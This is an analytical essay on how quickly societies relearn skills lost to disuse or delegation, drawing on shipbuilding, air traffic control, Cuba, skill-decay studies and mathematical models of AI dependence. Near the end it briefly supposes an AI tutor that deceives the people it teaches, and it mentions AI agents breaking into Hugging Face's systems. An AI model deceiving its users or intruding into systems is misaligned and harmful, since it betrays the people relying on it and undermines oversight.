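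The industry at least has more certainty about future work. In July 2026 the Navy ordered five Columbia-class and nine Virginia-class submarines for $76.6 billion (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). In a GAO survey described by The Maritime Executive, shipbuilders complained that boom-and-bust orders made it hard to keep good welders and shipfitters.

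### The Constellation frigate

In 2020 the Navy chose an Italian yard's frigate as the basis for its new Constellation class. Other navies already used the design, so the Navy expected to save time and avoid risk. It then made so many changes that, according to press reports in 2024, the share of the design that matched the original fell from about 85 per cent to less than 15 per cent. The ship also grew from 7,300 tons to more than 7,800.

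The Navy ordered six frigates, under options worth over $3.4 billion, before completing the basic and functional design, which sets details such as the routes of pipes and cables. More than three years after construction began, the functional design was still only 87 per cent complete. The first ship was due in 2026 but won't join the fleet before 2029. In November 2025 the Navy cancelled four of the six, and in April 2026 officials were still considering what use the other two would be.

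Barrow had made the same mistake with *Astute*, and EDF had made it at Flamanville. In 2009, GAO described how commercial shipbuyers settle a design before construction starts. These buyers typically get large, complex ships within about four years of signing a contract, while new types of US Navy ship commonly take more than a decade. Over the past decade, GAO made 17 recommendations to the Navy on ship design, and the Navy has yet to carry out 13. As with counterinsurgency before 2007, the advice was available in writing, but the people in charge did not follow it. It is less clear whether the Navy lost this discipline or never had much of it, since Oakley traces the Navy's shipbuilding problems back two decades.

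The Navy's next frigate will be based on a smaller Coast Guard ship, with few changes. *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026) reports that Gaucher has also stopped most changes to the Virginia class, and that any significant exception needs his signature. A freeze like this is quick to impose, and it helps workers learn because each boat is more like the last.

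In the 1970s, a heavy icebreaker for the US Coast Guard took five years from funding to service, but the current one will take at least ten. The Coast Guard has therefore ordered the first two of a new medium class from a yard in Finland, whose companies build about 60 per cent of the world's icebreakers. This should produce ships sooner, but it will teach American shipbuilders little unless the Finns also help them build the later ones. At Barrow, by contrast, Electric Boat's staff taught British workers on the job.

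### Why growth was faster in the 1940s

Labs estimates that naval tonnage under construction grew by 80 per cent between 2014 and 2024, or about 6 per cent a year. In the Second World War, monthly deliveries of American merchant ships rose tenfold in under two years.

Wartime submarines are a fairer comparison than plain cargo ships. In 1940 the Navy asked the Manitowoc Shipbuilding Company, in Wisconsin, to build submarines, which it had never done. Electric Boat supplied the plans and trained key staff. Manitowoc's first submarine entered service in November 1942, 17 months after the yard laid the keel, and the company built 28 by the end of the war. So a yard new to submarines could learn to build them quickly with help from an experienced one.

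But those submarines displaced about 2,400 tons under water and ran on diesel engines and batteries. A Columbia displaces 20,800 tons and has a nuclear reactor that must run for 42 years without refuelling. This greater complexity is probably the most important difference between the two periods, because it limits how far a yard can split the work into simple jobs for newcomers.

Quality standards are also stricter. In 1942 officials accepted less durable cargo ships to get them sooner. The Navy has much less room to do that with a nuclear submarine, because one bad weld can kill the whole crew. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the Navy tightened its rules for the parts that keep water out. Relaxing those rules would save some time, but the Navy could lose submarines that take a decade to replace.

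The country also has fewer shipyards. Sixteen yards built Liberty ships, whereas only two now assemble nuclear submarines, and eight build most Navy and Coast Guard ships of all kinds. More than 20 other companies make submarine parts for the two main yards, which takes some of the work off them. But about 70 per cent of the suppliers of critical submarine components have no competitor, so a problem at one firm can delay every submarine.

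In the 1940s shipyard work also paid well for the time, and the government stopped car production in 1942, which freed factories, materials and workers. It never conscripted civilians to work in shipyards, so the difference in compulsion between then and now is mainly in how the government treated companies and materials. Today the Columbia programme has priority over most other defence work, as GAO noted in 2023, but civilian industry carries on as usual and competes for the same welders.

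### Would an emergency speed things up?

One could argue that the present effort is weak evidence of how fast a country could rebuild in an emergency, because for years hardly anyone treated it as one. Congress began paying to expand the submarine industry in 2018, but the round-the-clock shifts and higher wages that rescued the first Columbia's schedule seem to have come much later. Progress then doubled within months. Workers can't have become twice as skilled in that time, so much of the earlier delay must have come from poor organization, missing parts or too few people on the job. On this view, recovery is slow in peacetime mostly because a country isn't willing to give up much for it.

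The Columbia figures are good evidence for that view, but they come from one boat, and some of the gain may have come at the expense of other boats. GAO found in 2023 that Electric Boat had already moved staff to the Columbia that it had planned to use on the Virginias. Total hours on submarines rose by only about 30 per cent in 2026. To double output across the whole industry, a government would need many more trained people and a second source for parts that only one company makes.

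Pressure can also slow a project down. Barrow's managers were under pressure to meet their schedule and earn their payments when they started building *Astute* without a finished design, and the rework delayed the submarine further. In the Second World War, aircraft plants already working at full capacity learned unusually fast under heavy demand, but they had designs they could build.

A war would also bring battle damage to repair. A third of American attack submarines are already in maintenance or waiting for it, compared with a target of a fifth. Repair yards employ many of the same trades as building yards.

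Weak pressure therefore probably explains much of the slow pace at existing yards, but less of the difficulty in creating new ones. Labs expects any yard new to Navy work to face a steep learning curve. Gaucher hopes to reach two Virginia-class submarines and one Columbia-class submarine a year by 2031, and Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, told Congress it would happen around 2032. Even if they are right, the expansion will have taken 13 or 14 years from when Congress began paying for it.

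## What separated the fast recoveries from the slow ones

The recoveries described so far took from hours to well over a decade. The table compares nine of them. It omits Britain's retired clinicians, New Jersey's COBOL programmers and the Stinger missile because lost skill was not the main obstacle in those cases.

| Case and loss | Who still had the skill | First usable output | Former level | Sacrifices |
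|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro: computer network | staff and retirees who knew the paper system | same day in most divisions | over five weeks in extrusion | at least 650m kroner, much extra work |
| US air traffic control: 11,400 controllers | supervisors, military controllers, non-strikers | same day | 2½ years for traffic, at least six for qualified staff | flights, rest, supervision |
| Cuba: fuel for tractors and buses | older farmers, tobacco growers | almost at once, on a small scale | over ten years for vegetables, beans and roots | a third of people's calories, most bus journeys |
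| US Army: counterinsurgency | special forces, allies, a few scholars | months, in a few cities | 3½ years to spread across Iraq | about 3,000 American lives by the end of 2006 |
| US shipyards: practice in building freighters | remaining shipyard workers, British designers | about a year | far surpassed within three years | durability, workers and steel for other industries |
| AccComp: accounting program | one expert manager, the vendor, rusty accountants | probably over a year for correct reports | unknown; clear progress after two years | accuracy, staff time |
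| British submarines: design and construction | American designers, some staff at Barrow | 9½ years from laying the keel | not clearly regained | £1.35bn over the contract price |
| French reactors: construction | few people in France, more in China | 17 years from first concrete | not yet | four times the planned cost |
| US submarines: experienced workers | two yards, thinly staffed | never stopped | 13 or 14 years, if forecasts hold | over $10bn |

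The recovery times in the table start from different events, and a nuclear submarine takes years to build even in an experienced shipyard. The table therefore exaggerates the differences in how fast people relearned.

### Experts and the difficulty of the work

Wherever people produced something useful on the first day, they had colleagues or neighbours who already knew how to do the work. However, having experts somewhere in the organization was not enough to restore the former level. Special forces understood counterinsurgency in 2003, but the regular Army took years to adopt it. Hydro's extrusion division recovered quickly at first and then stalled. Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) put its output at about 85 per cent of normal five weeks after the attack, no higher than in early April. Surviving experts mostly determine how soon the first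 output arrives. The rest of the recovery depends more on how fast other people learn and on repairing whatever else broke.

Newcomers learn faster when managers can split the work into simple jobs, as the wartime shipyards and lens makers did. Air traffic control is a good comparison because one employer was filling easy and hard posts at the same time. According to McLure's figures for six facilities around New York, by September 1985 Teterboro, a small airport without radar control, had 16 fully qualified controllers, two more than before the strike. The New York Center had 158, down from 344. Only 58 per cent of recruits nationally passed the academy, and managers estimated that the Center then lost 59 per cent of the graduates it received. On those figures, about one recruit in four would have qualified there.

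The Center was also unpopular. About 500 controllers offered to transfer to seven short-staffed centres, but only 30 were interested in New York. Still, the difficulty of the job probably explains much of the gap. The FAA moved some clerical tasks from controllers to 1,500 new assistants, but it couldn't divide a busy sector of airspace among beginners. In May 1987 GAO found staffing below the authorized level at nearly all of the 40 facilities it studied.

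Recovery was also faster where people tolerated lower quality. American officials accepted freighters that might crack, and Cubans ate worse food. The French regulator would not accept eight doubtful welds, which delayed EDF by three years. Controllers could maintain quality by handling fewer planes and keeping them further apart. Other organizations can often do the same by cutting volume, if their customers can wait.

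These two factors overlap a great deal. The work of building reactors and nuclear submarines is hard to split into beginners' jobs and leaves little room for mistakes, while work on a plain cargo ship is easier to divide and more forgiving. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of the two factors. It may be more accurate to treat them as a single factor, the complexity of the product.

### Outside help and pressure

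Outside help shortened several recoveries, mainly when the helpers had time to spare and could work alongside the learners. AccComp could call its former vendor, and Barrow had about 100 people from Electric Boat. Such help can make up for a lack of experts at home, but it may leave the learners dependent on the helper, as EDF now depends on outside help for site management.

Strong pressure also helped in the busiest aircraft plants Ilzetzki studied and on the first Columbia submarine, provided people already had a design they could build. But pressure can't help until somebody notices the problem. AccComp lost about a year because nobody had noticed, and the Army lost longer.

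The number of surviving experts and the complexity of the work seem to matter most of the five factors. No case in the table combined complex work, few experts and a fast recovery. Pressure and outside help are weaker predictors because they varied widely among the slow cases.

### The failures that nobody recorded

Even this modest conclusion depends on which cases people wrote about. A company that can't relearn a lost task may close or buy the service from someone else, and few researchers will hear of the failure. Countries that lost an industry and never tried to rebuild it don't appear in a table of recoveries.

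A gamble can also look like a good method when its failures are left out. The American shipbuilding programme succeeded even though work began before the yards were finished, but Barrow and EDF began before they had finished their designs and both lost years. Someone who knew only about the shipyards might advise every organization to start early.

Easy recoveries also go unrecorded, so the true range is probably wider in both directions than the table shows. The unrecorded failures are more worrying for emergency planning because they would lengthen the times at the slow end.

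### How long relearning takes in a mathematical model

Measured against these cases, the claim by Park and colleagues that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo looks extreme. Even the French nuclear industry, among the slowest, completed a reactor in 17 years. But none of the cases began with a society that had lost a skill completely, which is the situation the claim is about, so their model deserves a closer look. Suppose delegation ends, so that *D*, the share of work that people delegate, is zero. The forgetting term in their equation disappears, and the growth of human skill *H* then depends only on *H* itself, the learning rate α and ε, the capacity to relearn from nothing:

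$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)$$

Collecting everything that contains *H* on one side gives:

$$\frac{dH}{(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)} = \alpha\,dt$$

The left side splits into two simpler fractions:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{H+\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{1-H}\right)dH = \alpha\,dt$$

Integrating from no skill at all (*H* = 0) up to half of full skill (*H* = 0.5) then gives the recovery time:

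$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.01 this is about 4.6/α, and for ε = 0.25 about 1.4/α. Park and colleagues' figure of 2,000 time units came from 1/(αε) instead, and the two formulas differ enormously when ε is small. With their baseline α of 0.05, the times are:

| ε | 1/(αε) | Solution of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 29 |
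| 0.10 | 200 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 92 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 138 |

When ε is small, recovery time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so making ε ten times smaller adds about 46 time units, whatever its starting value. Even a society that kept very little could therefore recover in not much more time than one that kept ten times as much. Park and colleagues' own sensitivity test is consistent with this. Their recovery time rose 2.8-fold as ε fell from 0.25 to 0.01, whereas 1/(αε) would have risen 25-fold.

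The learning rate, α, matters much more, because halving it doubles the recovery time. Park and colleagues use several values. Their baseline is 0.05, with no stated unit of time. They set α to 1 as a placeholder when they estimate forgetting rates, and they get 0.013 a year from school test scores. With ε at 0.01, recovery takes about 350 years at a rate of 0.013 a year and under five years at a rate of 1 a year.

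### What school test scores measure

The 0.013 figure comes from mathematics scores in PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted learning and forgetting rates to the scores of 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the spread of the internet as their measure of delegation. Scores rose modestly in countries with little internet use, such as Indonesia and Turkey, and fell in countries with a lot of it, such as Finland and Sweden.

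Changes in PISA averages are a poor way to estimate how fast people could learn in an emergency. PISA tests a new group of teenagers each time, so a change in the average shows how one year group differs from an earlier one, not how quickly anyone learned. Also, no country in the data took the technology away and trained people intensively.

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students around the age of 15 gain about 20 points in a year of school. In Park and colleagues' equation, with α at 0.013 and no delegation, a student at the 2003 average would gain 2.4 points. Matching the 20-point gain would take an α of about 0.11, even though these teenagers study mathematics for only a few hours a week. The OECD warns against applying the 20-point figure mechanically because the pace varies between countries, but that variation is too small to explain an eightfold gap.

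Scores also change for reasons other than forgetting. OECD (2026) reports that the average mathematics score fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025, to the lowest level on record. But the score stayed close to its 2003 level until 2018, while smartphones were spreading, and then dropped sharply. In most countries students also reported trying less hard on the 2025 test than on the previous two. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic, curriculum changes and other trends could have contributed, and that their analysis can't establish causes.

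We can make a rough estimate of α from an actual emergency, the shortage of air traffic controllers after 1981. If the 13,200 fully qualified controllers of 1981 count as full capability, then α was about 0.37 a year as their number rose from 3,400 to 8,300 in about four years. But the FAA was now aiming for only about 12,500 controllers, three-quarters of them fully qualified. Measured against that goal, α is about 0.62 a year.

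| Source of the learning rate | α per year | Years from no skill to half, with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| School scores, 15 countries | 0.013 | about 350 (120 to 570 across the confidence interval) |
| One year's progress at age 15 | 0.11 | about 42 |
| Controllers, against the old workforce | 0.37 | about 12 |
| Controllers, against the FAA's new goal | 0.62 | about 7 |

The last two rows are crude. They are based on counts of certificates and a formula applied to a total loss, but the FAA kept a quarter of its qualified controllers and thousands of supervisors. Even so, a decade seems a far better guess than several centuries for relearning a demanding skill that a government urgently wants back.

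### What a decade of delegation would destroy

The claim about centuries also assumes that ten years of delegation would leave almost nothing. Most of Park and colleagues' own forgetting rates don't support that:

| Skill | Forgetting rate, converted to a year | Skill left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.004 | 96% |
| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 0.024 | 79% |
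| Finding the way without satellite navigation | 0.12 | 30% |
| Colonoscopy | 1.04 | almost none |

If the rates of forgetting and learning both come from the school scores, a decade of complete delegation removes 4 per cent of the skill, and about eight years without AI would restore it. Recovery would take centuries only if forgetting were about as fast as among the doctors and learning about as slow as in the schools. The doctors' rate is doubtful because it extrapolates a fall measured over about three months to ten years, and heavier workloads may have caused part of that fall.

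Organizations may forget more slowly than economists once believed. Earlier studies of the Liberty shipyards found that yards quickly lost what they had learned. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used original records from the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. But those yards were building ships the whole time, so the result suggests that a working organization can keep its know-how as workers come and go, not that it could keep it through 20 idle years.

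Alternatively, skill may hold up for a long time and then collapse. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts a threshold beyond which people do much worse unaided and find it disproportionately hard to go back to working alone. Park and colleagues' skill equation has no such threshold if delegation is constant. Recovery time in their equation increases with the length of delegation but levels off at about 4.6/α once the skill has gone. Researchers could distinguish these predictions by testing people with different histories of AI use. *The Silent Cost* says that a linear decline would refute its threshold.

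### Why people stay dependent in the model

Park and colleagues say that even removing the AI completely can't restore a skill that has fallen close to zero. This contradicts their equation, in which skill (*H*) always rises when delegation (*D*) is zero. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the state with no skill and no delegation as unstable, because skill grows from any small starting amount.

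The trap comes from a second equation, for how much people delegate. If everyone behaves alike, it simplifies to:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H) + \delta D\right]$$

*K* is the AI's capability, γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI and themselves, and δ is social pressure to do what others do. While the AI is at least as good as people, both terms in the brackets are positive or zero, so *D* never falls. Because the AI does the work better, people don't get the practice they would need to catch up. Once *K* reaches 1, nobody can outperform the AI, and people never choose to delegate less.

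Social pressure makes the trap harder to escape. At the baseline settings, where γ and δ are both 0.5, delegation falls only if *H* exceeds *K* by more than *D*. People who delegated half their work would cut back only if their skill exceeded the AI's by more than half the scale. Even with *K* at zero, people with little skill would keep delegating more and more work to an AI that could do nothing. This can't describe an emergency in which the AI has failed or somebody has switched it off, though it may describe fashion in ordinary times. Park and colleagues evidently see this, because they set *D* to zero when the AI fails in their simulations.

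*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result with different equations. If people delegate a fixed share of their work, their skill settles at the same level wherever it started. With the strength of forgetting used in the paper's examples, delegating half the work leaves people with a third of full skill, and delegating none restores all of it. A trap appears only when people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. Then, depending on where they began, some people end up highly skilled and independent, while others end up with no skill and rely on the AI completely. Beginners can fall into the second group after delegating a fairly small share, and better AI puts more people at risk. Both models trace the trap to the decision to delegate, which is suggestive, but neither has been tested against a real recovery.

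If that is right, forcing people to practise should help, and it does in Park and colleagues' simulations. With an AI at 0.9 of full capability, average human skill settled at 0.159. It rose to 0.305 when people had to do a fifth of their work without AI, and to 0.528 when they had to do two-fifths. Park and colleagues stress that the first increase, though 92 per cent, still leaves people with less than a third of full skill.

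The historical cases fit this account of the trap fairly well. Hydro's staff went back to paper because criminals had locked their computers, and Cubans parked their tractors because the diesel had run out. Cuba went back to tractors when oil returned. AccComp started adding automation to its new system soon after its accountants had relearned the work. Most of the recoveries in the table began because something outside people's control had ended the delegation or made it useless. They are therefore much better evidence of how fast people learn once they have no choice than of whether a society would give up an AI that still worked.

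## How long living experts remain available to teach

In the historical recoveries, surviving experts strongly influenced how soon people produced anything useful, and some were nearly unavailable. The engineers who taught Raytheon's new staff to build the Stinger missile were in their seventies. A country that delegates a skill loses its experts in stages. At first they stop practising but are still at work, where an employer can easily retrain them or ask them to teach. Once they retire, somebody has to find them and persuade them to come back. After they die, people can learn the skill only from documents, recordings and old equipment.

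### Forty years without newcomers

Suppose 100,000 people practise a profession from the age of 25 to 65, their ages are evenly spread, and the profession stops training newcomers today. Each year 2,500 people retire and nobody replaces them. The number still working after *t* years is:

$$N(t) = 100{,}000\left(1-\frac{t}{40}\right)$$

Half of the practitioners are still working after 20 years, and none are after 40. Retired practitioners could still teach. If they all lived to 85, the country would have 50,000 of them in year 40, and the last would die in year 60.

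Ages in real professions are seldom so evenly spread. If everyone were between 50 and 65, half would be gone in seven and a half years and all in 15. A hiring rush also leads to a wave of retirements later. The air traffic controllers whom the FAA recruited after the 1981 strike were of similar age, and large numbers of them reached retirement together in the 2000s.

The formula counts people who hold the job, whether or not they can still do it unaided. When a machine takes over the work, practice often stops at about the same time as training. In that case, the 50,000 people left after 20 years would have gone 20 years without practice.

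### How far a few experts can spread a skill

Teaching works in the opposite direction, and it can be very fast. Suppose each expert trains four people in two years, and everyone then teaches. The total multiplies by five in each round, so after *r* rounds 1,000 experts become:

$$1{,}000 \times 5^{r}$$

That gives 5,000 people after two years, 25,000 after four and 125,000 after six. The starting number matters little with this kind of growth. A country with only 200 experts would need one more two-year round to reach the same total.

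Several of these assumptions fail in practice. Many trainees drop out, and newly qualified people are rarely good teachers. In an emergency, the experts are also needed to do the work, as the controllers were in 1981. Trainees need something to practise on, and 100,000 student pilots would need many aircraft. Mistakes can also accumulate as each group teaches the next. Training Within Industry multiplied its trainers in roughly this way, but only for a ten-hour course.

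A slower version of the calculation is closer to the FAA's experience, in which about half the recruits failed and full qualification normally took four or five years. If each expert takes four trainees, of whom two qualify, and each round lasts four years, the number of experts triples every four years. The table applies both versions to the profession of 100,000.

| Years since training stopped | Experts still working | Years to regain 100,000, fast teaching | Years to regain 100,000, slow teaching |
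|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 25,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 38 | 5,000 | 4 | 12 |
| 39 | 2,500 | 6 | 16 |

Waiting 20 or 30 years adds only a few years to the recovery, and most of the damage comes near the end. But the table understates the recovery time in its last two rows, because it ignores experts who retire while they are still teaching. After 38 years the youngest expert is 63, and a four-year course would last until she was 67. Teaching therefore has to start some years before the last expert is due to leave, and a profession that only counts its remaining experts could miss that deadline.

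### How fast people lose a skill they don't use

The psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known summary of research on skill decay in 1998. They combined 189 results from 53 articles that tested people before and after a period without practice, as Tatel (2023) describes in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. Tatel reports that performance had hardly changed within a day of training, but was 1.4 standard deviations lower after a year or more without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at that point does worse than about 92 per cent of a freshly trained group.

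These figures are weak evidence about decades of disuse, because about half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2 per cent from gaps of more than a year. Tatel therefore carried out a larger analysis of 457 sources, limited to skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covered only training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

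People in such studies have often learned the task only recently. A surgeon who has operated for 20 years has practised far more, and would probably lose her skill more slowly. The monthly rates are a better guide to how people lose emergency training they never use. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 per cent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after earning their certificates, so a hospital that counted certificates would have badly overestimated how many of them could help.

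Psychologists who experimented on themselves recorded the longest gaps between learning a skill and relearning it. One learned to type in five months of daily practice early in the twentieth century, then tested how quickly he could relearn it after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. Like Ebbinghaus, these early experimenters relearned their skills faster than they had first learned them, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only a few enthusiastic researchers.

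An expert may not need to recover her full skill before teaching. A retired machinist with slow hands can still see that a student is holding a tool incorrectly. But she might not notice gaps in her own knowledge, so an employer would be wise to give returning experts some practice first. That would add weeks or months to the first round of training.

### How companies forget

A company can also lose a skill while all the people who had it are still alive. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. The first took about six times as much labour as the 112th, which took 226,000 hours. After that the hours per aircraft rose, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain.

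Because airlines' orders were uneven, Lockheed built as few as four aircraft in some years and as many as 42 in others, so it laid workers off and later had to train replacements. A union agreement made this worse by giving senior workers first claim on vacancies and letting them displace junior ones during layoffs. As a result, a single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

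Benkard fitted a model in which the company's experience, *E*, grows with each aircraft it builds and shrinks by 4 per cent a month. The labour needed for the next aircraft, *L*, then depends on how much experience is left:

$$L = A\,E^{-0.63}$$

*A* is a constant. At that rate of forgetting, 61 per cent of the experience held at the start of a year remains at the end. The formula implies that if Lockheed had built nothing for a year, the next aircraft would have taken about 37 per cent more labour. After five idle years it would have taken nearly five times as much, putting the company almost back where it began. The five-year figure extrapolates well beyond the data, because Lockheed never stopped for that long.

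Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who found that strikes and parts shortages could explain much of the rise in labour that Benkard attributed to forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on costs at a rival manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Costs at both Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas also returned to normal soon after strikes. But strikes are short, and supervisors kept working on the production line during these strikes, so the quick recovery doesn't show what would happen if a company dismissed its workforce and reopened ten years later.

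Estimates for the wartime shipyards differ even more. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* gives the figures from Linda Argote and colleagues' 1990 study. It also attributes a forgetting rate of 3 to 6 per cent a month to Thompson, who himself thought the rate might be zero.

| Estimate | Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty shipyards | 15–25% | 3–14% |
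| Thompson, Liberty shipyards | 0–6% | 48–100% |
| Benkard, Lockheed | 4% | 61% |

Thompson's result and Benkard's could both be right, because the shipyards worked continuously while Lockheed kept shrinking and expanding. If Benkard is even roughly right, an employer that keeps a small team working together will preserve much more skill than one that disperses its experts and keeps only their contact details.

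### Losing scientists and losing buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many of their people, and others lost much of their space. Waldinger (2016) used this difference in *Bombs, brains, and science* to compare the two kinds of loss.

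When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its research output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and remained lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary.

The comparison is useful because German departments could still read the dismissed scientists' published work and rebuild laboratories, but that didn't make up for the missing colleagues. Good scientists probably also attract and train others, so a department that loses them continues to recruit less well.

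Waldinger's result is a warning about the most demanding work, where a few experts matter most and newcomers take longest to replace them. He measured the output of research departments, where success depends partly on exceptional individuals and on competing for staff. A department could remain weaker than its rivals for decades even though Germany as a whole still had plenty of people who could teach physics. Restoring a known task, such as controlling aircraft or keeping accounts, requires competent people rather than the best in the world, so the result does not show that lost skills never return.

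### Junior hiring and the experts of 2040

AI can reduce the future supply of experts without anyone losing a job, if employers stop hiring beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025.

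Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young workers in exposed jobs weren't leaving faster, so the gap came from reduced hiring. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the knowledge in textbooks and written procedures more easily than the tacit knowledge of senior staff. If so, employers have good reason to keep their experts but little reason to train successors.

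Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and allowing for education reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 per cent to 9. The researchers argue that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, so the smaller figure could be too low. The gap is also much smaller in national surveys, including one from 2024 in which it was about 2 per cent and could have been zero. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released in November of that year, so it can't have caused any earlier fall.

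*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the job losses in the payroll study, where growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 per cent. When a graduate who wanted to be a programmer becomes a sales manager instead, unemployment doesn't rise, but there will be one fewer programmer to teach others in 2040.

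The number of people in exposed professions would change slowly even if the payroll figures are right and AI is the cause. Take the earlier example of 40-year careers and treat the gap among young workers as a gap in each year's intake from 2023:

| Hiring of newcomers | Workforce in 2040, compared with normal hiring |
|---|---|
| 19% below normal throughout | 8% smaller |
| gap keeps widening by 4 points a year | about 16% smaller |
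| stops completely at the end of 2026 | about a third smaller, before counting earlier shortfalls |

Some of the missing recruits may also enter these occupations later. Most workers aged 26 to 30 in the 2026 data were old enough to have started before the gap appeared, so it will take several more years to see whether the shortage persists as the younger group ages.

The number of experts is therefore unlikely to be the main problem in 2040. On the same assumptions, more than half of the people working at the end of 2022 will still be in their jobs, and the youngest won't retire until about 2062. Whether they keep doing the work themselves matters more. If they delegated it all in 2026, by 2040 they would have gone 14 years without practice, far longer than the gaps studied in nearly all research on skill decay. People hired after them might never have worked unaided, but would still be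 counted as experienced professionals in the statistics.

### Learning from records and from AI tutors

Optimists can reply that living experts matter less than they used to. Earlier generations left behind manuals and drawings, but a profession today can film thousands of hours of its work. An AI tutor could answer questions about all of it at any hour and teach a million people at once, which would remove the shortage of teachers in the arithmetic above. The school mathematics experiment gives this only modest support, because students who used the AI tutor did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI, and a human teacher had already taught them the material.

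Even specialists have failed to learn a skill from written records alone. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that no one succeeded using only written sources. Everyone who built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one, and some of those people couldn't say which details mattered.

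The United States also lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around the end of the 1980s. When it later needed more, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers reproduced the process, but the product was not right. The original material had contained an impurity that it needed, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers hadn't known this either, so no interview or film of them explaining their work would have revealed it. The engineers eventually made Fogbank again, which suggests that people with good instruments and enough time can replace some lost tacit knowledge by experiment.

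Video would probably help most with skills that can be seen, such as how a welder moves a torch, and less with judgement, such as when a surgeon should stop. Unlike a film, an AI tutor could watch a learner's attempts and correct them, but only if it has learned what good work looks like.

A tutor can also teach a flawed skill in a way that feels like real learning, which *AI as Teammate* calls mis-skilling. It cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading explanations from an AI made less accurate diagnoses than students who got no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Beginners have difficulty noticing such flaws. In another study it cites, at least 95 per cent of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had examined a simulated patient. *AI as Teammate* recommends that human experts check what learners take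 from AI, and it reserves some tasks entirely for human teachers.

People who had switched off an AI system because it was deceiving them could hardly rely on the same system to teach them how to manage without it, even though this is when they would most want an AI tutor. It might leave out a step, and nobody would know. An outage is a much easier case, since a copy of the tutor stored on separate computers could keep teaching as long as those computers had power.

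The risk also depends on the task. A farmer learning to plough soon sees whether the furrow is straight, but an accountant or a doctor may not find out for months that a lesson was wrong, as AccComp's staff discovered with their balance sheets. For work of that kind, a country could have its experts test a tutor by putting beginners through the course and examining them without AI. It could then store the version that passed where no later system could alter it. The experts would have to run the test while they were still in practice, because afterwards nobody could mark the exam.

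## Human learning time against the speed of an AI crisis

Even with willing teachers, a country may not have the years that a serious course takes. In July 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into a company's computers over a single weekend. The table compares the time people have needed to start or learn various kinds of work with the time crises have taken, in reality or in scenarios.

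| Scale | What people managed in that time | What happened, or might happen, in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | nothing | Spain and Portugal lost power, 2025 |
| Hours | starting a manual fallback they had prepared | AI agents got from a first opening to running programs inside Hugging Face, 2026 |
| Days | learning simple hospital tasks | the whole attack on Hugging Face |
| Weeks to months | learning one part of a lens grinder's job | the eight weeks between an early sign of trouble at OpenAI and its discovery of the attack |
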